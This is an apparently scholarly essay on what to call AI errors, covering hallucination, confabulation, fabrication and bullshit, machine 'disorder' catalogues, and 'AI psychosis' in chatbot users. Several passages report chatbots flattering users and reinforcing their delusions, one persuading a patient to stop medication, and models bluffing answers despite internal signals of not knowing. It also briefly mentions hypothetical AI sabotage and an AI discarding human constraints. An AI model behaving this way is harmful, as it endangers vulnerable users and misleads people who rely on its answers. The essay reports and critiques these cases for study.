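The reply answers the charge that researchers are mistaken about machine minds. It is weaker as a claim that the word has a settled meaning, since researchers may have dropped its old associations but still define it differently. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem in the journal version of their paper by proving their results for an abstract set of errors, without specifying what those errors are.

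Newcomers meet the word "hallucination" before they see any technical definition of it. No comparable technical sense of "delusion" or "psychosis" has become established in AI research, so someone who says that a chatbot is deluded is still borrowing directly from psychiatry.

### What a deluded model would need

A delusion is a belief, so a model must have beliefs to be deluded. One false sentence is poor evidence of belief, because a speaker can say something without believing it, as an actor does. In Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, researchers describe strengthening a single feature linked to childlike speech in a Haiku model. When asked its age, the model normally replied that it was an AI made by Anthropic, but with the feature strengthened it replied "I'm 5 years old!"

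Better evidence would be a stored piece of information that affects many different answers. When a prompt asks Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active on the way to the answer "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This at least resembles using a belief in reasoning, since someone who thought Dallas was in California would also answer "Sacramento".

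The second requirement is conviction. Confident wording is a poor guide to it. The models Nguyen and colleagues studied leaned towards answering many questions despite internal signals that no answer existed. That looks more like bluffing than certainty, although the models were small and answering an unanswerable question is not the same as holding a false belief. The negative scores of the four leading models are evidence of a kind of overconfidence, but a person who is overconfident about a mistaken date is not deluded.

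The third requirement is that the belief should survive contrary evidence, and the simplest model errors do not meet it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date each time, first 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January.

The correct date is in autumn. A man who believes he is on a secret mission describes the same mission each time someone asks.

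A chatbot may drop a false claim as soon as a user objects, or repeat it throughout a conversation. Repetition proves little about whether the chatbot holds a delusion, because each new token depends on all the text so far, including the chatbot's earlier mistake. A new conversation starts without that text, and a user could also end the repetition by deleting the mistake from the transcript. Dropping a claim doesn't prove much either, since a chatbot may also abandon a true one to agree with the user.

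A falsehood acquired in training is a stronger candidate for a delusion, because it can reappear in every new conversation, however many users have corrected it. But a conversation usually does not change the model's internal numbers, so the corrections do not carry over to the next one. Unlike a deluded person, who remains convinced after hearing objections, the model in a new conversation has received none. If the falsehood is a popular misconception, it also conflicts with ICD-11, which excludes beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts.

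A test for delusion in a language model would look for a false claim that the model's training text does not widely support. The model would have to make the claim in fresh conversations and under many rewordings of the question, and keep making it after being given good evidence against it in the same conversation. The claim would also have to affect the model's other answers and actions. Such a claim would be worth comparing with a delusion, whether or not the model experiences anything.

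Machines that keep learning from experience might come closer to having delusions. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) predicts that robots will acquire lasting habits of avoidance that look like phobias, much as insects repeatedly blocked by a lid stop trying to escape even after it is removed. A robot that once got stuck in a doorway might avoid it for months. The error would at least be the robot's own, and it would persist. But the robot would keep avoiding the doorway because it never went back and found it clear, whereas a person with a delusion can see contrary evidence and explain it away.

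### Psychosis and a paranoid program

"Psychosis" is harder to apply because it means a loss of contact with reality, which implies there was contact to lose. A text-only model has no access to the world beyond its training data and whatever a user or search tool supplies. It is also unclear whether the term would describe the model or a single conversation. The same model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and if one descends into talk of secret messages while the others stay sensible, the problem seems to belong to that conversation. Disordered output is not enough to establish psychosis either, since a scratched record can repeat a phrase endlessly, as the transcription model Whisper sometimes does.

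In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, at Stanford University, presented PARRY, a program that simulated a man who feared that the Mafia was after him. PARRY kept scores for fear, anger and mistrust, which rose and fell with the interviewer's words and shaped its replies. Psychiatrists who read interview transcripts did about as well as chance at telling PARRY from real patients. The imitation was impressive, but it could not show that patients' paranoia works by anything like Colby's rules.

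*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets out what evidence a stronger claim would need. Suppose a chatbot begins to warn that the user's neighbours are spies after a long exchange about surveillance. Researchers would first have to show that the exchange caused the warnings, by comparing the chatbot with a copy that had not been through it. They would then have to rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people, such as the chatbot imitating the tone of the conversation or continuing it like the plot of a thriller. Finally, they would need to test which theory of human paranoia the chatbot's behaviour fits, using an experiment for which rival theories predict different results.

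Ruling out imitation is likely to be the hardest part with language models, because their training text includes novels, patients' memoirs and psychiatric textbooks. PARRY had only the rules that Colby gave it, whereas a modern model can produce a convincing account of persecution by imitating the accounts in its training text.

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) also argues that matching symptoms is not enough. It says researchers should look inside a model for the computations that a theory of mental disorder describes, and check that they recur in different settings and produce the expected behaviour. This approach does not assume that the model has experiences. The paper also gives a practical reason to look, since an autonomous system with a computational counterpart of paranoia might refuse to cooperate or sabotage a task, even if "paranoia"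 is the wrong name for it.

### The case for psychiatric parallels

De Boer and colleagues argue that brains and models both have to make predictions from incomplete information, and that the two fields can learn from each other's errors. They do not claim that ChatGPT is ill, and they prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for chatbots. They stress that brains and models are similar in behaviour but have fundamentally different mechanisms.

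Their best evidence that such comparisons can help psychiatry is a 1990 study in which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used a network model to examine how brain chemicals such as dopamine alter the responsiveness of nerve cells. Changing a single unit's responsiveness does not necessarily improve its ability to detect a signal, but the same change across a network made signals easier to separate from noise. Researchers can alter one number in such a model and observe the effect, which they cannot do with a patient.

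The benefit to engineers is less clear. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients learn to ask whether a voice makes sense and whether other people hear it too. De Boer and colleagues compare this with having a model re-examine its output, consult outside sources or submit its answer to a second model. The comparison is apt, but the methods they cite already existed, and the paper gives no example of an engineer who found a new one by studying therapy. They also suggest that giving a model more computation resembles giving a patient more sleep, which is a looser comparison but harmless as a source of ideas.

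### Catalogues of machine disorders

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by the AI researchers Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, proposes a diagnostic manual for machines. It sorts 32 dysfunctions into seven groups and gives each dysfunction criteria, presumed causes, a human analogue and possible remedies. It calls an ordinary false answer "Synthetic Confabulation", or *Confabulatio Simulata* in Latin. It uses "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" for a model stuck in needless loops of reasoning, and "Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome" for a chatbot and a user who reinforce each other's false ideas.

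The framework describes itself as "unequivocally analogical, not literal", and its defence of the analogy is reasonable. Engineers need names for faults that recur across many conversations and that no single line of code explains, and psychiatrists have long described lasting patterns of behaviour before anyone knew the cause. A shared list could help people who report incidents recognise that they have seen the same fault.

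A manual of disorders needs a standard of health. *Psychopathia Machinalis* defines a disorder as a persistent departure from normal or intended operation that does serious damage. This definition is hard to apply to false statements. They are not intended, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they are a normal result of pretraining and that common tests then reward them. Calling them a disorder of the model attributes the fault to the model, when part of it lies in how people score its answers.

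The evidence for the 32 categories is also uneven. Watson and Hessami built them from published research, theory and publicly reported incidents, but did not test experimentally whether each is a separate condition. Some describe familiar faults, while the most alarming, "Übermenschal Ascendancy", describes an AI that discards human constraints as obsolete. The text of Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* explains that the scheme draws analogies with human psychology, but the headline presents the proposed categories as a count of dangers.

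Watson and Hessami classify faults by the behaviour they produce. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of 20 AI "cases" written like medical reports, classifies them by cause. It draws on the example of Thomas Sydenham, who grouped fevers by their timing in the seventeenth century. This helped doctors to recognise fevers but put together diseases that need different treatments. In *M-CARE*, a condition that arises in the "Shell" may call for a change to the model's instructions, while one in the "Core" may require further training.

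Model errors show why it helps to sort by cause. Judged by symptoms alone, an invented birthday, a miscounted letter and a repeated conspiracy theory would all count as "Synthetic Confabulation", but they need different remedies. A search tool may supply the birthday, spelling out the word fixes the count, and better training data would help with the conspiracy theory. An engineer investigating why a model counts too many Ds in DEEPSEEK needs to know that the model receives tokens instead of letters, which no psychiatric term conveys.

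## The proposed replacements: confabulation, fabrication, bullshit and plain error

Critics of the word "hallucination" mostly agree that a text-only chatbot perceives nothing, but they disagree about what to call its errors. Some prefer another term from psychiatry, some prefer "bullshit", and some want to stop describing programs in psychological terms. The invented court case is a good test of each proposal because a chatbot produced the text and a lawyer filed it, and a name for the error can draw attention to either of them.

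### Confabulation

*How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) discusses an early version of the proposal, which Benj Edwards made in the technology magazine *Ars Technica* in 2023. Edwards admitted that "confabulation" was imperfect too, but thought it a better metaphor than "hallucination" because ChatGPT fills gaps in its data with plausible words. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *MIT Technology Review* the same year that he also preferred "confabulation" because it was the correct term in psychology.

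Smith and colleagues made a fuller case in a medical journal that November. They argue that a chatbot makes things up under the influence of what it has absorbed, as a confabulating patient does, rather than seeing something that isn't there. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid than "hallucination".

Benning (2023), in *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, adds a clinical distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. When a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent and it invents a case, the question provoked the confabulation, much as Henry gave a false answer when a doctor asked about his marriage. When a chatbot adds a false detail nobody asked about, the error is closer to spontaneous confabulation.

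The word fits the invented case in several ways. The citation is detailed and plausible, it fills a gap, and calling it a confabulation does not imply that the chatbot meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues also say that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, but this is doubtful, because they define it as producing incorrect details that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect, and Henry sincerely believed that he had been married for four months. The word therefore suggests that the chatbot believed the case was real. It also suggests damage, although ordinary pretraining is enough to produce such errors.

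Pantsar and Fabry object that confabulation in the strict sense is a failure of personal memory, in which someone seems to remember an event from their own past. A chatbot has no such past, and the lawyer was not asking about one. In a looser sense, the word also covers healthy people who give false reasons for their choices, like the shoppers who said they chose stockings for their softness when all the stockings were identical. Pantsar and Fabry object to this sense too, because people confabulate to make sense of things that matter to them, and they say there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

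Smith and colleagues also hope that the comparison will help engineers. Confabulation often follows damage to the right side of the brain, so they liken a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, and the person who checks its output to the missing right hemisphere. They expect future systems to combine several specialised models in a similar way. Having someone check a chatbot's citations is good advice because some of them are false, but the comparison with the brain adds little to that advice.

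Some errors have nothing to do with gaps in memory. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 for two times the derivative of 3x². The derivative is 6x, so the correct answer is 12x, but the program answered 12. Berberette and colleagues think it misread "two times" as an instruction to differentiate twice. They therefore want several psychological terms instead of one, including suggestibility for errors caused by false statements in the user's question and source amnesia for losing track of where information came from.

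They illustrate source amnesia with a case very like the lawyer's. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores (animals that eat dead matter) and then to give a citation for its description. It cited a paper that does not exist and summarised it. "Source amnesia" describes the model's failure to identify where its description came from well, but it does not explain why the model invented a paper, since a person with source amnesia can say that they have forgotten where they read something.

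### Confabulation as a measurement

Some computer scientists use "confabulation" in a narrower sense that does not depend on memory or belief. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford apply it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers the program uses to pick tokens.

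Their test needs no answer key. The researchers put the same question to a model several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "1932" and "It opened in 1932" count as one answer. To form the groups, they use a language model to judge whether two answers each imply the other. They then measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simplest version, if p is the share of answers that fall in a group, the spread is

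semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings score 1, and ten answers with ten different meanings score about 3.3. A high score is a warning that the model is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times and got three different dates, the score would have been about 1.6, the highest possible for three answers.

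The test groups answers by meaning because a model can phrase one answer in many ways, and comparing only the wording would count those differences as uncertainty. Even with grouping, the test cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model always gives the same wrong year for the bridge, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if it always gave the right year.

Kim and colleagues use the same word differently, for confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects. They use "semantic illusions" for errors that some rewording does correct. They also try changing the instructions and how the model picks its tokens. The table applies both definitions of the word to a model that gets someone's birthday wrong when first asked and never expresses doubt.

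| What the model answers when asked again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A different wrong date each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong date each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| The right date half the time, and assorted wrong ones otherwise | Confabulation, when the answer is wrong | Semantic illusion |

Farquhar's team measures whether the answer is stable, and Kim's measures whether the model can produce the right answer at all. Both are worth measuring, but a reader who sees "confabulation" in a research paper cannot assume either meaning. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the meaning may differ even within one researcher's work.

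The label Kim and colleagues assign also depends on how many rewordings they try. An eleventh might produce the right answer, which would change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion, and no further rewording could change it back. The researchers therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on what the model cannot retrieve.

Their figures suggest that the models do not closely resemble patients who confabulate. Inviting the models to say "I don't know" cut the share of wrong answers labelled as confabulations from 36% to 4%, mostly because the models expressed uncertainty instead. Smith and colleagues note that patients who confabulate are often unaware of their deficits, whereas the models, in most of these cases, admitted ignorance at least once when the instructions allowed it.

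The distinction could still help a lawyer deal with an invented court case. If the model gives the right precedent when the lawyer rephrases the question, rewording may be enough. If no rewording works, the model probably needs outside information, such as a legal database. Kim and colleagues found that methods that supply outside information corrected about a fifth of confabulations, while most other methods corrected almost none.

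### Whether confabulation has value

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, also prefer "confabulation", but unlike most critics, they prefer it because they think the errors are a by-product of something useful. People who lack information often make sense of a situation by telling a coherent story about it, and Sui and colleagues argue that models do something similar. Training a model never to confabulate might then make it worse at telling stories and explaining things.

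To test this, they trained a program to estimate how much a passage resembles a story, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran it on three collections of dialogue with replies labelled for hallucination. Hallucinated replies scored higher on average than truthful ones in all three, with 0.62 against 0.52 in FaithDial, 0.66 against 0.56 in BEGIN and 0.66 against 0.64 in HaluEval. More story-like replies also scored higher for coherence.

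This is weak support for a claim about language models. People wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes replies by people and by programs. The gap is smallest in HaluEval, the only collection whose hallucinated replies all came from ChatGPT. The link with coherence is statistically significant in an analysis of more than 65,000 replies, but the paper's pseudo-R² is 0.004, which means that knowing how story-like a reply is barely helps to predict how coherent it is.

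The general idea is still plausible, since a program that could only repeat documented facts could not write a novel. The value of invention depends on what the user asked for. A law teacher might want an invented case for an exam question, with named parties and a tidy ruling. In a court filing, those details make an invented case harder to recognise as false.

### Fabrication

The psychiatrist Robin Emsley argued for "fabrication" in *ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations – they're fabrications and falsifications* (2023). Readers can understand the word without medical knowledge. It was the most popular alternative in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' survey of researchers, although only a minority chose it.

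"Fabrication" describes an invented court case accurately in one respect, because the parties, the court and the ruling are all made up. A judge who reads that a citation is a fabrication knows that the problem is more serious than a wrong page number. But people usually fabricate evidence or an alibi to deceive someone. Sui and colleagues cite this suggestion of malice as a reason to prefer "confabulation".

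The word "fabricated" can also make the wrong person seem dishonest. "The lawyer filed a fabricated case" sounds as though the lawyer forged it, when he may have trusted a chatbot and failed to check. Forgery and failing to check are different kinds of misconduct, though a lawyer who later lies about where the citation came from is guilty of more than carelessness. "The lawyer filed a case that ChatGPT had fabricated" makes the source clear, but suggests that ChatGPT had a motive.

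"Fabrication" is also too narrow to replace "hallucination" everywhere. A model that repeats a popular misconception or wrongly counts two Ds in DEEPSEEK has not fabricated anything.

### Bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to ChatGPT. In Frankfurt's account, a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A guest who lectures a dinner party about a wine region he has never read about is bullshitting, even if he gets some of it right by luck.

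Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit from soft. A speaker who produces hard bullshit intends to mislead the audience about his aims, like a dinner guest who wants to pass for an expert. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that it also produces hard bullshit if a design that makes its text look like the work of someone with beliefs counts as an intention.

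They restated the argument in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, using a lawyer's fictitious citations from 2023 as their example. They contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose eyes normally inform him about the world but fail when he sees a dagger floating in front of him. ChatGPT, they write, never tries to represent the world, so an invented case is not a failure of something that usually works.

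That explains well how the citation came about, but it makes "bullshit" a poor name for the error. On this view ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things", so a real precedent it cites is bullshit too. A court separating the real cases in a filing from the invented ones needs a word that applies only to the invented ones.

Writers who adopt the term easily forget this. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) explains that bullshit need not be untrue, but then describes asking three versions of ChatGPT for the standard academic references on a technical subject and dismisses the results as "bullshit, appearing plausible but untrue". Used this way, the word means much the same as "hallucination".

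Whether chatbots are indifferent to truth depends on what indifference means. If it means that they care about nothing, they may well be indifferent, but so is a pocket calculator, which still gives right answers. Users therefore cannot judge how far to trust a chatbot's output from this kind of indifference. If it means that the truth has no influence on what a chatbot produces, the claim is more informative but hard to defend.

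Training is one reason the bullshit thesis does not always fit. Pantsar and Fabry point out that developers adjust a model after pretraining partly to make its answers more accurate. If correct answers score higher than wrong ones, the truth influences what the model later produces. This holds even for tests that reward guessing, because a correct guess still scores higher than a wrong one. The thesis fits better where training rewards whatever users like to hear, because flattery can earn a high rating whether or not it is true.

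Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about a state capital depended on its internal features for Texas, and its signals for familiar names help determine whether it answers at all. These findings count against the Scientific American article's claim that there is little reason to connect a chatbot's outputs with any internal representation. Kim and colleagues tested detectors that estimate a model's uncertainty in different ways, and those that read its internal states did best at catching confabulations, including errors whose wording gave no sign of doubt.

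Such signals do not make a chatbot honest. Someone who suspects he doesn't know the case but cites it anyway is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than someone who is sincerely mistaken is. The internal evidence therefore counts against the general claim that truth has no influence on a model's output, but makes the comparison with a bullshitter more apt for some individual errors.

Hicks and colleagues also want a word that keeps responsibility with people, because they worry that "hallucination" treats the program as an agent and so draws blame away from its programmers and users. "Bullshit" may not avoid this problem much better. Pantsar and Fabry object that a bullshitter has an agenda and that ChatGPT has none. They also object that the argument for hard bullshit moves from the program's intentions to the intentions people can attribute to it, and then to its developers' intentions, for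 which they find no evidence.

A lawyer who cites a case as authority without looking it up fits Frankfurt's description better than the chatbot does. He has an agenda, he knows the court will assume he has read the case, and he hasn't checked whether it exists.

If the lawyer complains to the chatbot, it may well apologise. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots produce apologies because people say such things, and they give reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologise. A human apology expresses remorse and accepts responsibility. Here the responsibility would still lie with the lawyer and perhaps with the company that sold the product.

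### The argument against all three mental metaphors

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry want to end this search for a better metaphor from the human mind. They use George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's conceptual metaphor theory, in which a metaphor succeeds if understanding the source helps people understand the target. They say a metaphor can fail in three ways. The source and target may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms", which omits the venom. There may be no workable way to match their parts, as in "mathematics is poetry". Or the source may be unclear, as in "life is hell", since people have very different ideas of hell and know more about life than about it.

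They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways because chatbots have no conscious perceptual experience, perception does not match the production of language, and researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. In their view, "confabulation" fails because chatbots have no personal past to misremember and because its definition is disputed, and "bullshit" fails because chatbots have no agenda.

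Disagreement about the metaphor's source is the least convincing of these objections. Psychologists divide human memory into several kinds and argue about them, but people still understand what computer memory is. A metaphor needs only a few associations that most people share. "Hallucination" usefully conveys that the invented case seems real and isn't, but it also misleadingly suggests a mind that perceives.

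Pantsar and Fabry consider the reply that ordinary speakers have a simpler idea of hallucination than scientists do. They answer that ordinary speakers also disagree among themselves, and cite research on words such as "pain" and "lying". Such disagreement shows that the words are somewhat vague, but not that they explain nothing.

Their argument is stronger when they ask what a mental metaphor adds that "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong" would not. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report that "hallucinations" may suggest human traits and mislead people about how the model learns, but the report still uses the word. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive for such choices, since "hallucination" may hide a weakness in a product. They offer no evidence of one, and researchers were using the word for faults before chatbots had a mass market.

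### Plain words and what they lose

"Error" has the advantage that people already apply it to machines without crediting them with minds. A thermometer, for example, can have an error of two degrees. But the word suggests something small and accidental. A lawyer who hears that chatbots make errors in citations may check the page numbers but not whether the case exists. "Hallucination", despite its faults, conveys that the whole thing may be unreal.

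The remedy is to name the kind of error. "Nonexistent case", "misquoted ruling" and "miscounted letters" are as plain as "error" and also indicate what to check. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* objects that "hallucination" groups together very different problems, including missing source material, unclear prompts and tampering with training data. A general word like "error" isn't misleading about the cause, because it gives no explanation at all, but it also groups these problems together.

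Pantsar and Fabry themselves think "error" is slightly wrong, because software engineers use it for a flaw in a program's development. But a language model will produce some false statements even when it works as designed. Pantsar and Fabry suggest "issue" instead, which is accurate but so mild that it would hardly warn anybody.

The linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who has studied how descriptions humanise machines, go further in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They write that AI cannot "make up" facts and does not make "mistakes". They recommend describing what people use a system to do, often with its input and output. Instead of "ChatGPT hallucinated a case", a reporter might write that a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a filing and the output cited a case that does not exist.

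This sentence is longer, but it states who did what, which changing the noun alone would not do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb gives ChatGPT the role of a speaker. Likewise, "ChatGPT made an error" makes ChatGPT the actor and leaves out the lawyer.

But Bender and Inie's rule is stricter than it needs to be. People say that a clock is wrong or that a calculator has made a mistake without supposing that either has a mind. The risk of confusion is greater with a program that writes fluent sentences and calls itself "I", which justifies using such words carefully but doesn't justify banning them. The method also works better for a single incident than for research, because a researcher comparing thousands of false statements needs a short name for them.

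"Undesirable output" would fit their approach because it refers to text and not to a mind, but what counts as undesirable depends on someone's desires. Pantsar and Fabry, who list "undesired" among their plain alternatives, define desired patterns as those that developers think most likely to satisfy users. False output can satisfy a user, as an invented precedent may satisfy a lawyer until opposing counsel looks it up. The phrase also covers insults and instructions for making weapons, so it doesn't identify the problem as a false statement.

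Berberette and colleagues use "irregularity" once when they argue against "hallucination", but they hardly propose it as a replacement. The word implies a departure from normal operation, although the same process produces both true and false citations. It also often suggests fraud when used about accounts or elections.

A few critics of "hallucination" suggest "mirage" instead. A mirage is a real optical effect that a camera can record, and the viewer's mistake is to take it for water. The word therefore attributes the false perception to a lawyer who takes an invented citation for a precedent, rather than to the chatbot. In that respect it is the most accurate of the metaphors. But a mirage occurs naturally, so the word leaves out the company that made the chatbot. A mirage also disappears as the traveller approaches, whereas an invented citation looks just as convincing on a second reading.

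Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms are common and becoming more so. They want researchers to develop other ways of describing models alongside the human-like ones. This seems sensible for false statements, since "confabulation" led to useful tests even though the clinical comparison is loose. The table shows what each term suggests when applied to the invented court case.

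| Term | Perception | Memory | Intent | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false perception by the chatbot | None | None | A temporary lapse in the chatbot |
| Confabulation | None | A gap that the chatbot fills | None to deceive | A defect in the chatbot |
| Fabrication | None | None | Usually to deceive | Whoever seems to have invented the case, possibly the lawyer |
| Bullshit | None | None | To sound convincing, true or not | The chatbot's indifference, or the design that makes it sound convincing |
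| Mirage | A real appearance that the lawyer misreads | None | None | The lawyer's reading, with no maker |
| Irregularity | None | None | Sometimes a hint of fraud | Unclear |
| Undesirable output | None | None | None | Depends on whose wishes count |
| Error | None | None | None | Left open |
| A description of who used the chatbot for what | None | None | Only that of the people involved | The people the sentence names |

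## "AI psychosis" as a name for what happens to users

Critics of the term "AI psychosis" argue about what to call a person's illness and how much of it to attribute to the chatbot. More is at stake here than in the debate over "hallucination," which is about what to call a piece of text, because a doctor who is too quick to blame the chatbot may miss another cause that needs treatment.

### From a hypothesis to a headline

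The idea predates the phrase "AI psychosis". In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who later co-wrote the report on the man with the secret mission, published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He was raising a hypothesis rather than describing patients. In July 2025 he submitted a follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025).

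By then the press was reporting cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a review of 17 cases by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues, drawn from news articles published between April and June 2025. On September 18, Robert Hart wrote in *Wired* that a "catchier definition has taken off in the headlines": "AI psychosis". Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told him that a dozen patients had needed hospital treatment that year after psychotic episodes in which AI played a significant part. Five days later, O'Toole (2025) noted the phrase as recent in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

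Doctors were using the term too. In August 2025, Caldwell and Ho submitted a case report, *Machine madness* (2025), whose full title refers to "artificial intelligence psychosis".

It is not clear who coined the phrase. Østergaard stated the hypothesis, but the titles of both his articles refer to delusions. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, an article on the Russian science site N+1, credits the name to two Montreal psychiatrists, Hudon and Stip. But in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) describe the idea as having already emerged, and the headlines appeared before their paper.

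The phrase spread faster than research on it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (August 2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

### Whether it is psychosis

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, considers "AI psychosis" a misnomer and prefers "AI delusional disorder", because the reported cases centre on delusions. He told *Wired* that "there is no evidence" of AI affecting the other features of psychosis, such as hallucinations. Some of the patients have delusions and no other psychotic symptom, a condition psychiatrists call delusional disorder.

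By the usual definitions, however, delusions alone are enough to count as psychosis. The current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires one or more of delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech, according to Hudon and Stip. In the National Academy of Medicine interview *What is AI Psychosis?*, Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis adds disorganised behaviour to the list but also requires only one symptom. He counts delusional disorder among the psychotic disorders. "Psychosis" is therefore correct for these patients but broad. Someone who associates it with hearing voices and incoherent speech may not recognise it in a brother who has neither symptom but is certain that he has a secret mission.

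MacCabe's replacement term, "AI delusional disorder", is too narrow. Delusional disorder is a specific diagnosis that does not fit a person whose delusions are part of a manic episode or schizophrenia. The man with the secret mission was severely manic, so the term would be wrong for his illness.

People also use "AI psychosis" for users who are not psychotic. Girgis works with patients in the early stages of psychosis and rates their conviction on a scale from 0 to 6. A rating of 3 to 5 means that an unusual idea is causing problems but the person still has some doubt, and only a 6 is a full delusion. Yet he says that AI psychosis occurs whenever a chatbot strengthens an unusual idea, even if conviction rises only from 20% to 30%. He also applies the term to suicidal thoughts that a chatbot has reinforced, though he says they technically do not fall under it.

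Girgis describes another kind of case that he thinks is probably more common and gets less press. A chatbot persuades someone with schizophrenia to stop taking medication, and the symptoms return. This can happen even if the chatbot never discusses the patient's delusions. Training the chatbot to stop agreeing with grand theories would not help this patient, who needed better advice about medicines.

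### The word "AI" and the question of cause

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that "AI psychosis" implies that AI directly causes the illness, which may not be true. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis".

Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it. Long nights with a chatbot may likewise be a symptom, since someone whose psychosis is beginning may use the chatbot more and tell it about the delusions. Or the chatbot may worsen or bring forward an episode that would have happened anyway.

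Some overlap between chatbot use and psychosis is bound to occur by chance. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis also most often begins at those ages.

A case that Sarma helped to report shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had worked on language models herself, according to López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, and the chatbot told her, "You're at the edge of something." That reply is damaging evidence against the chatbot, but she was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant,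 both of which may have contributed. Caldwell and Ho's patient had a concurrent substance-induced psychosis.

The word "associated" leaves all these explanations open. It also doesn't specify what the chatbot did, which is acceptable while nobody knows. The term "AI-associated delusion" can meet both MacCabe's concern about symptoms and Sarma's about causes. It means a delusion that arises, grows or takes its content during chatbot use. The term leaves out the occasional patient who also hears voices, but it fits most of the reported cases.

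### Madness for two, and existential drift

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) try to name a process instead of an illness. Their title, *Technological folie à deux*, borrows a French psychiatric term, "madness of two", for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They argue that a vulnerable user and an agreeable chatbot can form a similar loop, in which each builds on what the other has just written. This term has an advantage over "AI psychosis" because it gives investigators a reason to read the chat log as well as examine the patient.

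The comparison fails because a true folie à deux involves two deluded people, and there is little evidence that a chatbot can hold a delusion. Dohnány and colleagues anticipate this objection and explain that when they apply "belief" and "delusion" to chatbots, they mean only that the chatbot plays the part of someone who has beliefs. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a study of how chatbots respond to simulated delusional users, summarises their idea as a "single-person echo chamber", which is probably closer to what happens than a delusion shared by two.

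*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), a preprint critical of both terms, proposes the concept of "existential drift", in which a person's whole way of experiencing the world gradually moves away from the one other people share. This goes deeper than epistemic drift, in which a person acquires unusual beliefs. Hudon and Stip draw a related distinction between judging that something is real and feeling that it is. People with schizophrenia often lose the feeling, so the world looks the same as before but seems empty or dreamlike.

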